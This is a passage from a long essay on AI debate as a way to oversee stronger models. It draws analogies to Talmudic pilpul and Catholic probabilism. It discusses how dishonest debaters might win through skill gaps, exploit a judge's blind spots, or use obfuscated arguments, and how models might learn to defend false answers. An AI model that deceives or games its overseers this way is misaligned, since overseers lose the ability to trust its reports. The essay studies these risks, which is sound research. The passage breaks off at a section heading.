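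An AI debater that earns reward only for the verdict has no such attachment to its beliefs, so this result probably doesn't carry over, but another might. If the debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, they can rule out the truth, and no later argument in the model brings it back. In long debates, the most combative strategies then do worse than ones that can end in a stalemate. A judge who can reopen settled points would reduce this danger but make the debate longer.

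### Skill gap and truth advantage in a contest

None of these models includes skill at arguing. A simple contest formula shows how it could enter. This is an illustration, with numbers chosen to be easy to follow. Let h be the honest debater's skill and d the dishonest debater's. The honest side wins with probability

a·h^r / (a·h^r + d^r)

where a is the truth advantage and r is how strongly skill counts. An a of 3 means that between equally skilled debaters, the odds are three to one in favour of the truth.

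| Truth advantage (a) | Dishonest side's skill relative to honest side's | Weight of skill (r) | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | equal | any | 75% |
| 3 | double | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | double | 2 | 43% |
| 1.5 | equal | any | 60% |
| 1.5 | double | 2 | 27% |

Equal skills cancel here too, so the honest side wins 75% of the time at any shared skill level. At r = 2, however, the dishonest side needs to be only about 1.7 times as skilled as the honest side to win half the time.

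The formula is the Elo formula in different notation. A value of a = 3 corresponds to a lead of about 190 Elo points, and a = 1.5 to a lead of about 70. Doubling one side's skill raises that side's rating by about 120 points when r = 1 and about 240 when r = 2.

The fourth row is more worrying for AI debate, because self-play keeps the debaters about equally skilled. If both become too skilled for the judge to follow, a may fall from 3 to 1.5, and the honest debater then wins only 60% of the time, even with no skill gap. Honesty would still be the better strategy in training, because it wins more often than it loses, but 40% of verdicts would be wrong, and repeating the debates would correct only the random errors.

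The formula treats a as fixed, so it doesn't show whether a falls as debaters improve. Engels and colleagues have some evidence on this. They gave every model one Elo rating as a judge, based on how often it reached the right verdict, and another as a debater, based on how often the judge got it wrong. When the same model argues both sides, the debater rating tracks something close to the inverse of a. They then compared both ratings with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply.

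The debater rating was flat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, so *a* held steady as both debaters improved. The judge rating rose, so *a* was larger with more capable judges. Two other question sets showed a similar pattern, but on a fourth, BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The models covered a narrow range of strength, since the best would have beaten the worst in about 83% of Chatbot Arena votes. They date from early 2025 or before, and each set had only 20 questions. The models were following prompts and had not been trained against these judges, so they had no chance to learn a particular judge's quirks.

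Engels and colleagues also estimate what happens when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the probabilities. For an overall gap of 400 points, the best chain of debates succeeds 51.7% of the time, compared with between 9.4% and 13.5% for their other three oversight games. These scores aren't directly comparable, because a judge who guesses at random is right in 50% of debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. Since the debaters' line was nearly flat, most of the shortfall in debate presumably comes from how weak the first judge is. A judge who can barely follow the question can reach wrong verdicts even if the debaters have no special talent for deception.

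### Searching for the judge's mistakes

In *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Ngo called debate probably the most exciting direction in safety research at the time. In a comment on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk, gave a general reason to expect an eventual fall.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that writes sentences and a person who rates each one from 1 to 100. He argues that even if the AI optimizes only for the rating of its current sentence, it will learn to exploit flaws in the person's judgment. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad developed under pressure from human persuaders (how it evolved is disputed), so there is no reason to expect it to withstand a much more powerful search for persuasive sentences.

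The argument can be put in numbers. Let V be a sentence's real value and D the judge's error, so that the rating is U = V + D. Picking the sentence with the highest U selects for high V and high D at once. Yudkowsky gives two cases, both with independent, normally distributed V and D that average zero:

- If V and D both have a variance of 1, a sentence rated 3 has an expected value of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5.
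- If V has a variance of 1 and D a variance of 10, a sentence rated 11 has an expected value of 1 and an expected error of 10. Most of its apparent quality is noise.

These cases are milder than Yudkowsky's conclusion, because in both a higher rating still means a higher expected value. A sentence rated 6 in the first case has an expected value of 3, so searching harder still finds better sentences on average, though their value rises less than their ratings. Searching harder makes the result worse only if the judge's errors are much larger for some sentences than for others, because a harder search will then select more of the sentences with large errors.

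Yudkowsky's example is the early search engine AltaVista. Pages that used the word "omelet" often tended to contain omelet recipes, so counting the word worked well. Then spammers filled their sales pages with the word. Hardly any such pages had existed before, so testing the method on the earlier web would not have revealed the problem. Software attackers similarly look for inputs that would never occur by accident.

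To compare this with the milder cases, suppose that one argument in 10,000 hits a blind spot and gets a rating of 10 whatever its value, while all the others behave as in Yudkowsky's first case. An adviser who looks through 100 arguments will almost certainly miss the blind spot, and the highest-rated argument will be worth about 1.8 on average. If the adviser looks through a million, about a hundred will hit the blind spot, and these will be rated above all the others but be worth zero on average. The debaters that Khan and colleagues studied chose from at most sixteen arguments.

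Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky's argument and took it as a reason to try debate, because debate will "hopefully increase the maximum complexity of arguments that humans can reliably evaluate." Ngo expects this to fail at some point and hopes that by then debate will have helped researchers find a more scalable way to align AI, but reported no strong intuition about whether that hope is justified. Another commenter suggested that the maximum might rise if a judge rates single steps of an argument without seeing the rest. A mathematical proof judged this way can get more complex without any step getting harder to judge. It is unclear whether ordinary arguments can be split up like this, and the team at OpenAI ran into that difficulty with obfuscated arguments.

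Yudkowsky's AI has no opponent, whereas in a debate both sides search equally hard for arguments. Suppose that the ratings of arguments for each answer are normally distributed with the same spread, that the average is half a standard deviation higher for the true answer, and that the side with the higher-rated argument wins. The honest side then wins 64% of the time if each side offers one random argument, and about 80% of the time if each offers the best of 100. The rating of the best of many arguments varies less from one debate to the next than that of a random argument, so the true answer's higher average has more effect on who wins. Equal search can therefore increase the honest side's advantage, which fits Khan and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive.

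Suppose the judge also has the blind spot, and both sides search a million arguments. If both sides can exploit the blind spot, both will find it and get a 10, so each has an even chance of winning. The opponent has cancelled the liar's gain from the trick, but the advantage of arguing for the truth is gone too. If the blind spot helps only the false answer, the honest side loses every time, as it did with the judge who believed that 91 was prime.

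This calculation leaves out a real opponent's ability to reply. As Liu and colleagues observe, exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. The judge who believed that 91 was prime would probably change her mind if the rules let Bob show her that 7 × 13 = 91. Someone misled by a quotation taken out of context will usually see the problem after reading the rest of the page. But some errors may survive an explanation, as optical illusions do, and two debaters who search hard would end up using those.

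Charlie Steiner, also commenting on the post, doubts that debate is a fair game in this sense. In Go, no stone can rearrange the board so that the opponent has no way to win, but an argument might influence a human judge so that the opponent can't win. Steiner adds that if developers have to repair the judge's weaknesses first, safety comes from the repairs, and debate is only a way of searching for answers the judge will approve of. That goes too far if the opponent can do some of the repairs by pointing out mistakes as they come up, but it applies to mistakes that no reply can fix.

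Ngo's post also suggests letting debaters make predictions that experiments can check, since science advanced much faster once people did this instead of relying on argument alone. Even a skilled debater can't change a thermometer's reading by arguing, but the judge still has to decide what the reading proves.

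## Talmudic argument and its rabbinic critics

Scholars of Jewish law argue from texts and can rarely settle a question by experiment. Rabbinic academies have for centuries trained students to argue this way with great skill, but several eminent rabbis came to think that the training led students away from the truth. These rabbis knew the practice firsthand, so their complaints help to show what can go wrong when everyone argues well.

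### How Talmudic argument works

The Talmud has two layers. The Mishnah is a collection of legal rulings and opinions that tradition credits to Judah the Prince, around the year 200. The Gemara is a much longer commentary in which later rabbis ask what the Mishnah means, compare it with other early teachings and try to resolve contradictions. There are two Talmuds, the Babylonian and the Jerusalem, and "the Talmud" usually means the Babylonian.

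In its broad sense, pilpul is the penetrating style of argument that fills much of the Gemara. The name comes from a verb meaning "to spice". The Jewish Encyclopedia's *Pilpul* illustrates it with a dispute between two people holding the same garment. Each says "I found it" and "it belongs entirely to me". Under the Mishnah's ruling, each must swear that no less than half of it is rightfully his, and then they divide it.

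The rabbis first ask why the text includes both "I found it" and "it is mine", since someone who says he found the garment is already claiming to own it. After a few failed answers, they decide that the text covers two cases, one in which each party says he found the garment and one in which each says he bought it. They then ask why one case wouldn't have been enough, and answer that finding and buying differ enough that a ruling on one would not have settled the other.

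The rabbis next compare the ruling with the views of other authorities. Ben Nanos had objected to letting both sides swear when they contradict each other. The rabbis reply that here both oaths could be true, because the two may have picked the garment up together and each swears only to a half. Symmachus would have divided disputed property without any oath. The rabbis answer that the sages added this oath as a deterrent, since otherwise anyone could seize a stranger's garment and leave with half of it.

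A listener can follow each of these steps and object to it. But the rabbis assume that the Mishnah wastes no words and that its rulings fit with those of other authorities, so when a text looks redundant or inconsistent, they look for a distinction that resolves the problem. As a safeguard, disputants who have reached a result one way look for a second proof in case somebody refutes the first, which makes the conclusion more stable in the sense that Brown-Cohen and colleagues require.

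### Brilliance in the Talmud

The rabbis of the Talmud admired clever arguers but did not fully trust them. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, they ranked a "Sinai", a scholar with a firm command of tradition, above an "uprooter of mountains", a brilliant disputant. Rava, a leading Babylonian rabbi, warned that the finer the distinctions in an argument, the more likely its conclusion was to be false.

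Rabbi Meir is the best-known case. In the tractate Eruvin (13b), translated in the Posen Library's *Conflicting Interpretations of the Law*, Rabbi Aha bar Hanina says that Meir had no equal in his generation. Yet the law does not follow Meir, because his colleagues could not fully understand his reasoning. He would declare a ritually impure thing pure, or a pure thing impure, and justify either ruling. *Eiruvin 13a-b* (2013), a commentary on the website of the Talmud translator Adin Steinsaltz, explains that the sages could not tell which of his statements were the law.

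Their caution makes sense because a convincing argument is weak evidence if the person making it can argue almost as convincingly for an incorrect ruling. Suppose an ordinary scholar can make a convincing case for 80% of correct rulings and 20% of incorrect ones. Hearing him make such a case should quadruple the odds that the ruling is correct. If Meir could make a convincing case for 99% of correct rulings and 98% of incorrect ones, his arguments would multiply the odds by only about 1.01. His sincere opinion might still have been the best available, but his colleagues couldn't tell from his arguments what it was.

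Meir is closer to a lone consultant than to an AI debater, though, since nobody in his generation could argue against him on equal terms. The passage illustrates the danger of a large skill gap when judges can't follow the argument. It doesn't show whether an equally skilled opponent would have helped. His colleagues also kept learning from him. In the longer version of the passage in Sefaria's *The Oral Talmud with Benay Lappe and Dan Libenson Episode 13*, Judah the Prince says he is sharper than his colleagues because he once sat behind Meir, and would have been sharper still if he had sat in front.

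The rabbis also had a standard test of cleverness, which was to argue that a creeping animal is pure when the Torah declares it impure. The same page of Eruvin mentions a student at Yavneh, an early centre of rabbinic learning, who had 150 reasons for calling a creeping animal pure. Ravina, a later rabbi, argues that a snake is pure even though it kills and the corpses add to the impurity in the world, so a creeping animal that doesn't kill must surely be pure too. The reply is that a thorn can also kill and is not impure, so killing has no bearing on whether something is pure.

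Refuting this argument was easier than inventing it, as Irving and colleagues would expect, but everyone knew the answer in advance and could be sure the argument had a flaw. The student at Yavneh would also have been harder to refute. If each of his 150 reasons was meant to suffice alone, an opponent would have had to answer all of them, whereas a chain of reasoning fails if any step does. In the Jerusalem Talmud's version, translated in the Posen Library's *Yerushalmi Sanhedrin*, the student could argue either side in a hundred ways, and the other rabbis remark that he "did not know how to issue rulings."

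Even so, the rabbis wanted judges to have this skill. In the tractate Sanhedrin (17a, Sefaria translation), Rav says that only someone who can argue that a creeping animal is pure may sit on the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases. In the Jerusalem Talmud, Rabbi Yohanan says that someone who cannot argue the point in a hundred ways may not look for grounds to acquit the accused.

On the same page of Sanhedrin, Rav Kahana says that if all the judges in a capital case vote to convict, they must acquit. The court could not convict on the day it heard the evidence, because a judge might think of a ground for acquittal overnight. If every judge has already decided on guilt, nobody will argue for acquittal, and the delay serves no purpose.

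Sefaria's *Unanimous Juries in Louisiana* treats a unanimous conviction as a sign of collusion, because the judges failed to make the "impossible" arguments they owed the defendant. On either explanation, the absence of an opponent is a fault in the procedure and weak evidence about guilt. Conviction requires a majority of two, so a court of 23 judges could convict by 22 to 1, but the rule would stop it from convicting by 23 to 0. The more obvious the guilt, the greater the risk of an acquittal, and a judge who noticed this could secure a conviction by pretending to have doubts. A token opponent would satisfy the rule without making the search for defence arguments that the rule is meant to ensure.

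A story about Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish shows what a real opponent contributes. Resh Lakish, a former leader of robbers, had become Yohanan's pupil, brother-in-law and partner in argument. In Sefaria's *Bava Metzia 84a*, the two quarrel bitterly during a discussion of when a sword or knife counts as finished, and Resh Lakish falls ill and dies. The rabbis send the quick-witted Elazar ben Pedat to console Yohanan. Whatever Yohanan says, Elazar cites an early teaching that supports it. Yohanan replies that Resh Lakish used to raise 24 objections to a statement, Yohanan would give 24 answers, and the law became clearer as a result. He says he already knew he was right and didn't need someone to agree with him.

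Objections are useful in this story because Yohanan might have failed to answer them. He also wanted to hear them, since he and Resh Lakish were both trying to clarify the law. An AI debater has no such reason to welcome objections, so their benefit depends on a judge who can tell whether each reply answers the objection.

### Pilpul and hilluk in Poland

The narrower kind of pilpul grew out of an effort to make Jewish law consistent. Between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries, the Tosafists, a school of French and German commentators, compared passages that seemed to conflict. They might decide that one passage was imprecise, or treat it as an exception and explain why the exception was needed. According to the YIVO Encyclopedia's *Talmud Study*, consistency often took priority over the most apparent meaning of the text.

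At the end of the fifteenth century, scholars in several Bavarian towns made drawing such distinctions an exercise in itself. Jacob Pollak, who had studied in Regensburg, brought the method to Kraków, where he opened Poland's first yeshiva, or Talmudic academy. His pupil Shalom Shachna founded another in Lublin, and the method spread from these two cities across eastern Europe.

A student practising pilpul in this sense looked for difficulties in a single passage and in its standard commentaries, by the eleventh-century French scholar Rashi and the Tosafists. He might ask why the speaker used a phrase the sentence didn't need, and answer that a shorter sentence might have invited a particular misunderstanding. A hilluk, from a word for dividing or distinguishing, combined many such problems and solutions into a new interpretation of the whole passage, and the head of the academy usually delivered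 it. Neither exercise drew on the rest of the Talmud. This made new interpretations much easier to produce, because each had to fit only the page being studied, but the results were often forced.

Natan Note Hannover described the routine in 1653, in an elegy for the Jewish communities of Poland. Students brought their difficulties, and the head of the academy answered each one. He then gave a hilluk, in which he pointed out contradictions among the Gemara, Rashi and the Tosafists and resolved them. His resolutions contradicted one another, so he offered more until the passage was clear.

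In Irving and Askell's game, the liar who called a puppy a cat also had to keep inventing explanations, but a single pixel could eventually settle the dispute. A hilluk was finished when the speaker had resolved all the difficulties he had chosen to raise. Passages elsewhere in the Talmud might have provided a similar test, but convention excluded them.

### An argument from silence

The Jewish Encyclopedia analyzes a later example from *Sha'agat Aryeh*, a book by the eighteenth-century scholar Aryeh Leib Gintsburg. Jews may not keep leavened food of their own during Passover. Under Torah law, an owner can comply by mentally declaring any he has to be no more than dust. Commentators disagree about why this works. Rashi derives the declaration's effect from an expression in Scripture, while the Tosafists see the declaration as a weak way of giving up ownership. Nissim Gerondi agrees with the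 Tosafists and adds that a weak way is enough because the ownership is itself weak. His reason is that nobody may benefit from the food from noon on the day before the festival.

Gintsburg tries to prove the Tosafists right from a discussion of a different question.

1. The Gemara records the view that the declaration no longer works after noon, because by then the owner has no real ownership to give up.
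2. An objector cites an early teaching that someone who remembers during the festival that he has left leaven at home should make the declaration then. This suggests that it still works.
3. Rabbi Aha bar Jacob replies that the teaching is about dough that has not yet leavened, which the owner may still use.
4. Gintsburg notices another possible reply. Yose the Galilean allowed people to use leaven during the festival for anything except eating. If the early teaching follows Yose, the owner still has full ownership to give up, and the objection fails.
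5. If the Tosafists are right, this reply would not have worked, because a weak declaration cannot end the strong ownership that Yose's view implies. If Rashi is right, the declaration works however strong the ownership is, so the reply would have been a good one.
6. Nobody in the Gemara gives this reply. Gintsburg infers that it was not available, and therefore that the Tosafists are right and Rashi is wrong.

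The argument is ingenious, but it rests on the assumption that the rabbis had considered every possible reply and used the only one that worked. The encyclopedia calls this highly improbable. Aha may have known he could cite Yose but preferred an answer consistent with the accepted law, since most authorities had rejected Yose's view.

A judge in an AI debate makes the same inference when she takes a strong debater's failed objection, like the one about the passport, as a sign that there are no better ones. But Aha was taking part in a discussion rather than trying to win, and may have had other reasons for choosing his answer. A trained debater might also leave out a sound objection because the judge responds better to a different one.

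Gintsburg wrote that he had left his pilpul out of *Sha'agat Aryeh* because "it is all vanity and of evil spirit". He evidently did not consider this argument pilpul, yet an encyclopedia uses it as an example. The YIVO Encyclopedia says that this was a general problem with published commentaries, because what one scholar dismissed as pilpul another admired as brilliant insight. Scholars who had spent their lives with the texts still disagreed about which arguments were forced.

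### What the critics objected to

The most famous attack comes from Judah Loew ben Bezalel, the sixteenth-century rabbi known as the Maharal of Prague. He says that students who want to sharpen their minds should learn carpentry or play chess, because then "they would not engage in falsehood", which spills over into practice. This translation is from the blog post *Chess in Jewish theology and practice* (2009), which places the passage in his *Tiferet Yisrael*. Sholom Dovber Schneersohn, a leader of the Chabad movement, paraphrases the passage in *Chapter XXXI* of a guide for Talmud students, but places it in another work, *Derech Chayim*. The English version of his paraphrase has "a profession or humor" in place of carpentry and chess. Many other rabbis protested, including Yair Bacharach in the responsa *Havot Yair*. But the Jewish Encyclopedia calls the attacks futile, and the method remained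 dominant into the nineteenth century.

One complaint was that scholars used pilpul to show off. In a sermon, Ephraim Luntschitz, a preacher whom the Maharal influenced, described an elderly rabbi who teaches a hilluk "even though he and everyone else know that the true meaning is different." The sermon also describes intelligent young men who did not shine at pilpul. Their fellow students considered them inept, and they gave up learning when they married. Yaacov Dovid Shulman quotes the sermon in a passage reprinted as *The Maharal on the Yeshiva Cirriculum* (2016). Solomon Luria of Lublin, who accepted pilpul in moderation, complained that heads of academies made their reputations with intricate hillukim and left students to teach one another the basics.

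Luntschitz described a system of rewards that drove out people who might have been good at finding the plain meaning. An AI debater has no reputation to make, but training on a judge's verdicts can likewise remove its honest habits if they don't help it win.

A more serious charge is that the arguments were bad. The Maharal called them contrived and unfounded. Schneersohn reports that the Maharal also denied that practice with false arguments could lead to true ones, because the two do not resemble each other at all. If he were right, listeners should have little trouble telling them apart, which would be good for debate. Isaiah Horowitz, another critic close to the Maharal's circle, worried more about mixtures of true and false ideas, and held that one untrue idea among very many true ones makes the whole forbidden.

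Horowitz's rule works for a student who can find the untrue idea. A student who only suspects there is one is in the position of a judge facing an obfuscated argument, and if he followed the rule, he would reject nearly every long argument, whether or not it was sound.

Critics also objected to scholars who argued towards a conclusion they had already chosen. At the yeshiva that Hayyim of Volozhin founded in 1803, teachers considered it dishonest to force an interpretation onto a text just to explain away a disagreement. Preachers sometimes took this backwards reasoning to extremes, claiming that Pharaoh had refused to free the Israelites because of certain Talmudic principles, and that Joseph had fallen out with his brothers over a point of rabbinic law.

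When an experimenter assigns an AI debater a side, the debater's conclusion is fixed too. This does little harm by itself if an equally good opponent has to defend the opposite conclusion. In the Polish academies, plenty of people raised objections, but nobody had to defend the opposite conclusion. Students pointed out contradictions so that someone could resolve them, and nobody stood to gain by showing that two texts really disagreed.

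The last charge is that pilpul led to bad rulings. The Maharal blamed it for leaving students without a clear grasp of the law, so that they had to research every judgment. Schneersohn compared issuing a ruling based on a false insight to killing people. Defenders answered that nobody meant to decide real cases this way. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, the leading practitioners avoided writing down their results so that they would not influence practice. Rabbis who needed a ruling could turn to the *Shulhan Arukh*, a widely printed law code. The Maharal and Horowitz, as Schneersohn reports them, do not name any ruling that pilpul got wrong, so it is hard to say how much damage it did.

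The Maharal also thought that people who practise false arguments get used to falsehood and become more foolish. Similarly, an AI model might learn to defend false answers in debates and then keep doing so when answering ordinary questions. Whether this happens depends on how training generalises, which we can't learn from rabbinic experience.

Much of this criticism is about the arguers' motives, such as a desire for admiration or novelty, which AI debaters need not share. But the charge that an audience may be unable to tell a real distinction from a forced one applies to them directly. The evidence for this charge is mixed, and much of it comes from committed opponents of the method. Luntschitz's audience knew that the hilluk was false, so his academy was knowingly rewarding the wrong thing. Meir's colleagues are a better example of an audience that couldn't tell, as are the scholars who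 disagreed about which published commentaries were pilpul.

### Defences and later methods

Defenders of pilpul usually argued that it sharpened students' minds and taught them to think independently. Teachers also set riddles for this purpose. In one from the late fifteenth century, two boys are born in the same year, and the younger reaches the legal age of thirteen first. The solution is that they were born in a leap year, when the Jewish calendar has two months called Adar. The elder was born on the 29th of the first Adar and the younger on the 1st of the second. Thirteen years later there is only one Adar, so the younger boy comes of age on the 1st and the elder on the 29th.

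Anyone who knows the calendar can check this answer, which makes it a good exercise in a way a hilluk was not. Chess and carpentry, which the Maharal recommended because they involve no falsehood, also show a student his mistakes, since a bad joint won't fit however well he defends it. Luria thought even pilpul was acceptable for students who had already mastered the texts, if they didn't spend too long on it. The Maharal's followers replied that the exercises were too attractive for students to limit them, and had already replaced the study they were meant to prepare students for.

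Schneersohn distinguished genuine pilpul from false. In genuine pilpul, a student first learns the plain meaning of a passage in an orderly way and only then looks for subtleties, in order to reach a legal ruling. A student who gets lost in the subtleties can return to the plain meaning. This is sensible advice for anyone facing a more skilled arguer, but the judge in an AI debate may have no such basic understanding of the subject to return to.

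Elijah ben Solomon, the eighteenth-century scholar known as the Vilna Gaon, wanted students to learn the Bible, grammar and the Mishnah before the Talmud. He took care to establish the correct text and to see how each passage fitted into rabbinic literature as a whole. Gintsburg also held, in his published work, that nobody should interpret a passage without consulting all the relevant material. These changes made forced readings easier to expose, because an opponent could cite evidence from anywhere in the literature.

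Hayyim of Volozhin, who followed the Gaon, kept to the plain meaning even when it contradicted a classical commentary or the *Shulhan Arukh*. Scholars could therefore conclude that two authorities disagreed. They were less willing to say this about passages in the Talmud. If the plain readings of two passages conflicted, they would correct one of the texts or interpret it less straightforwardly, so some pressure towards a fixed conclusion remained.

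Hayyim Soloveitchik, rabbi of Brisk (now Brest, Belarus), brought back fine distinctions at the end of the nineteenth century. While the older pilpul examined every line of a discussion, he looked mainly at the legal conclusions, often those in the code of the medieval scholar Maimonides. When two conclusions seemed to conflict, he tried to show that they concerned different things. This approach, known as the Brisker method, soon dominated the Lithuanian academies and still prevails in most of their successors.

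The YIVO Encyclopedia gives an example about prayer. Maimonides writes in one chapter that prayer without proper devotion is not prayer and must be repeated, but in a later chapter that someone who recited only the first blessing with devotion need not repeat the prayer. Soloveitchik reconciles the two rulings by distinguishing two kinds of devotion. One is the awareness of standing before God, which has to last throughout because without it there is no prayer at all. The other is attention to the meaning of the words, which the law can reasonably require for only part of the service.

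Soloveitchik finds the same distinction in the Talmud and points to a difference in Maimonides' wording of the two laws. Followers of the method also look for a case in which two interpretations would lead to different rulings, to make sure that the interpretations differ in more than wording. These are better checks than a hilluk had. But Maimonides may never have meant to require devotion beyond the first blessing, and this simpler reading also removes the contradiction.

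The method relies more on sharpness than on broad knowledge. This helps explain its appeal to students, since those with talent could master it fairly quickly. Someone sharp enough can probably find a distinction to reconcile most pairs of conflicting laws, so finding one is weak evidence that it is correct, for the same reason that Meir's arguments were weak evidence for his rulings. We also can't check with Maimonides, who died in 1204, which kind of devotion he meant.

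## Catholic casuistry and the rule of the probable opinion

The rabbis who attacked pilpul mostly blamed the people who argued. Catholic theologians had a similar quarrel in the seventeenth century, but it was largely about a rule for deciding when an argument was good enough to act on.

### What a casuist did

Catholics confess their sins to a priest, who has to decide whether an act was sinful and whether to absolve it. Many cases were hard. For example, if a merchant lent money and so gave up the profit he could have made by trading with it, could he charge interest to make up for this, or was that usury? Theologians called casuists worked through such cases in handbooks and treatises, which confessors consulted.

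The casuists often disagreed, so confessors needed a way to choose between them. Schuessler (2026), in *Probabilitas*, explains that medieval theologians called an opinion probable if competent scholars held it. The word did not refer to numerical chances, which mathematicians began to calculate only in the mid-seventeenth century. Respected experts can hold opposite views, so scholastic authors could call both views probable and still rank one above the other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy* (2014). In modern terms, a claim and its denial can't both be more than 50% likely.

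Someone faced with two probable opinions could traditionally follow either the more probable one or the safer one, meaning the one that carried less risk of sin.

### Medina's rule

Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican professor at Salamanca, proposed the more lenient rule that people may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. Theologians call this doctrine probabilism. Medina proposed it in a commentary on Thomas Aquinas, which the Catholic reference site New Advent dates to 1577.

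Suppose six good theologians think the merchant may charge interest and twenty equally good ones think he may not. Under the older rules he should not charge it, but under Medina's rule he may, even if he finds the twenty more convincing.

The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* sets out a serious argument that probabilists made for this. They held that a doubtful law does not bind, because a legislator has to make a law known before anyone can be obliged to obey it. If competent experts reasonably deny that a law exists, the legislator has not made it known. Opponents replied that this assumes what it has to prove, since a law isn't really in doubt when the case for it is much stronger than the case against it.

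The rule covered only whether an act was lawful, so a priest could not rely on it to decide whether a baptism was valid, and a debtor could not use it to get out of a debt. No one could use opposite opinions at the same time. A priest unsure whether midnight had passed on a Friday night could not both eat meat because Friday was probably over and put off his evening prayers because it probably wasn't.

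Medina's rule spread quickly. The Jesuit theologian Terill wrote that Catholic theologians of all schools were probabilists until 1638, which was true with a few exceptions.

### How permissions accumulate

A fixed standard of support gets easier to meet as more people write. Suppose some practice is wrong, and each author who considers it has a 5% chance of finding a respectable argument for allowing it. If the authors work independently, these are the chances that the practice becomes permissible:

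| Number of authors | One supporter is enough | Five supporters are needed | A majority is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 0.3% | almost none |
| 100 | 99% | 56% | almost none |

According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, most probabilists wanted an opinion to have the support of five or six learned theologians who had reached it independently, and they did not count authors who merely collected others' views. This safeguard works well in a small literature but weakens as the literature grows or authors become more ingenious. If each of a hundred authors' chance of finding a respectable argument for an opinion rises from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least five support it rises from 56% to about 98%, though majority support is still very unlikely. Real authors read one another, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the chance of finding five supporters would still rise.

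Medina's rule also gives opponents of a practice little to gain from arguing against it. A theologian who shows that the case against the practice is stronger has not changed what anyone may do. To change that, he has to show that the case for it has no serious support, which is much harder. In an AI debate one side wins only if the other loses, but under Medina's rule both opinions can count as probable, and later authors can build on either.

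Mental reservation is a good example. It means saying something false aloud and silently adding words that make the whole sentence true. A series of small steps could lead to it:

1. Someone hiding a fugitive from a persecutor may give an answer with two ordinary meanings and let the persecutor misunderstand.
2. If a second meaning is acceptable, he may supply one in his head. "I have not seen him" becomes "I have not seen him today".
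3. The completed sentence is true, so it isn't a lie, and swearing to it isn't perjury.
4. If saving a life is a good enough reason to do this, so is protecting one's honour or property.

Some casuists went at least this far. Pope Innocent XI condemned the last two steps in 1679, and a London publisher printed the condemnation in Latin and English as *A Decree Made at Rome, The Second of March, 1679*. Under one condemned proposition, a man could swear that he did not do something he did, if he silently meant another act or another way of doing it. The next allowed this whenever it was useful to protect life, honour or goods, or for any act of virtue. A third allowed a man who got a public office through a gift or a recommendation to take the required oath with a mental reservation, on the grounds that he need not confess a hidden crime.

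The English preface, which is hostile to Catholics, applies the doctrine to the murder of Sir Edmund Berry Godfrey, a London magistrate whose death in 1678 had fed an anti-Catholic panic. In its example, a witness could swear he knew nothing of the murder, meaning only that he knew nothing he was going to tell his questioners.

By then a listener can learn almost nothing from an oath. Someone who compared the whole doctrine with the plain rule against false oaths would probably reject it. But under Medina's rule nobody has to make that comparison, because each step needs only enough respectable support.

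### Pascal's attack

The most famous attack on the casuists came from the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who two years earlier had helped found the numerical study of chance. Pascal sided with the Jansenists, a Catholic movement with severe views on sin and grace whose great rivals were the Jesuits. Pope Innocent X had condemned five Jansenist propositions in 1653.

Pascal, in *The Provincial Letters* (1656–57), has a narrator put innocent questions to a Jesuit, who proudly quotes his authorities in reply. The Jesuit explains that "a single very grave doctor" can make an opinion probable, since a studious man would not hold it without good reason. On his account, when two doctors disagree, a person may follow whichever opinion suits him. A new opinion is weak at first but becomes safe if the Church leaves it uncensured for long enough. The casuist Caramuel praised his colleague Diana for making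 probable some opinions that had not been probable before, so that people who acted on them no longer sinned.

Pascal also shows how casuists got around clear commands by redefining words. The Gospel, as Pascal's Jesuit quotes it, tells people to give alms out of their superfluity. The casuist Vasquez held that whatever people save to improve their own or their relatives' position is not superfluous. By that definition hardly anyone, even a king, has anything superfluous, so the command stands but almost never applies. Gregory XIV had denied assassins the right to take refuge in churches. Some casuists defined an assassin as someone paid to kill, which left out a man who killed as a favour to his friends.

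Casuists probably did hold at least some of the views that Pascal mocked. Innocent XI's list of 1679 includes the opinion about alms, even the mention of kings, and another opinion Pascal quotes, which allowed people to seek out occasions of sin for a good purpose. But satirists pick the worst examples, and Pascal invented the Jesuit. Neither Pascal nor the decree shows how many confessors applied these views.

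Rome also rejected the opposite extreme. Alexander VII condemned the *Letters* in 1657, and in 1690 Alexander VIII condemned a Jansenist theologian's claim that people may not follow even the most probable opinion in favour of liberty.

### Critics inside the Church

Many critics of probabilism had no connection with the Jansenists. Probabiliorists held that a person may take the less safe course only if the case for it is stronger than the case against it. In 1656 the Dominicans, Medina's own order, urged their members to adopt this view.

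Between 1670 and 1672, Tirso González, a Jesuit who taught at Salamanca, wrote a book defending probabiliorism. The general of the order refused to let him publish it. Pope Innocent XI took González's side and in 1680 ordered the Jesuits to let their members argue against probabilism. González became general himself in 1687, but his book did not appear until 1694.

Under their own rule, probabilists did not have to give up probabilism when someone made a better argument against it. A confessor who found González more convincing could still regard probabilism as a probable opinion and follow it, unless Rome ruled it out.

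The popes did not go that far. Alexander VII condemned 28 lax propositions on 24 September 1665 and another 17 on 18 March 1666. *Denzinger EN 1980*, part of a standard collection of Church documents, gives them in English. One proposition allowed a knight to accept a duel so that nobody would think him a coward. Another counted an opinion in a recent book as probable unless someone had established that Rome had rejected it, which is close to what Pascal's Jesuit had said. Innocent XI condemned 65 more in a decree dated 2 March 1679 and posted in Rome two days later, bringing the total to 110.

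Neither pope's list includes Medina's rule. Innocent XI condemned the claim that people always act prudently if they rely on some probability, however slight. This raised the standard of support but didn't require anyone to compare the two sides. Otherwise, the popes mostly condemned bad conclusions one at a time and left the rule in place, so ingenious authors could keep producing new ones. Correcting an AI judge's known mistakes has the same drawback if debaters can still earn reward by finding others.

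### Liguori's settlement

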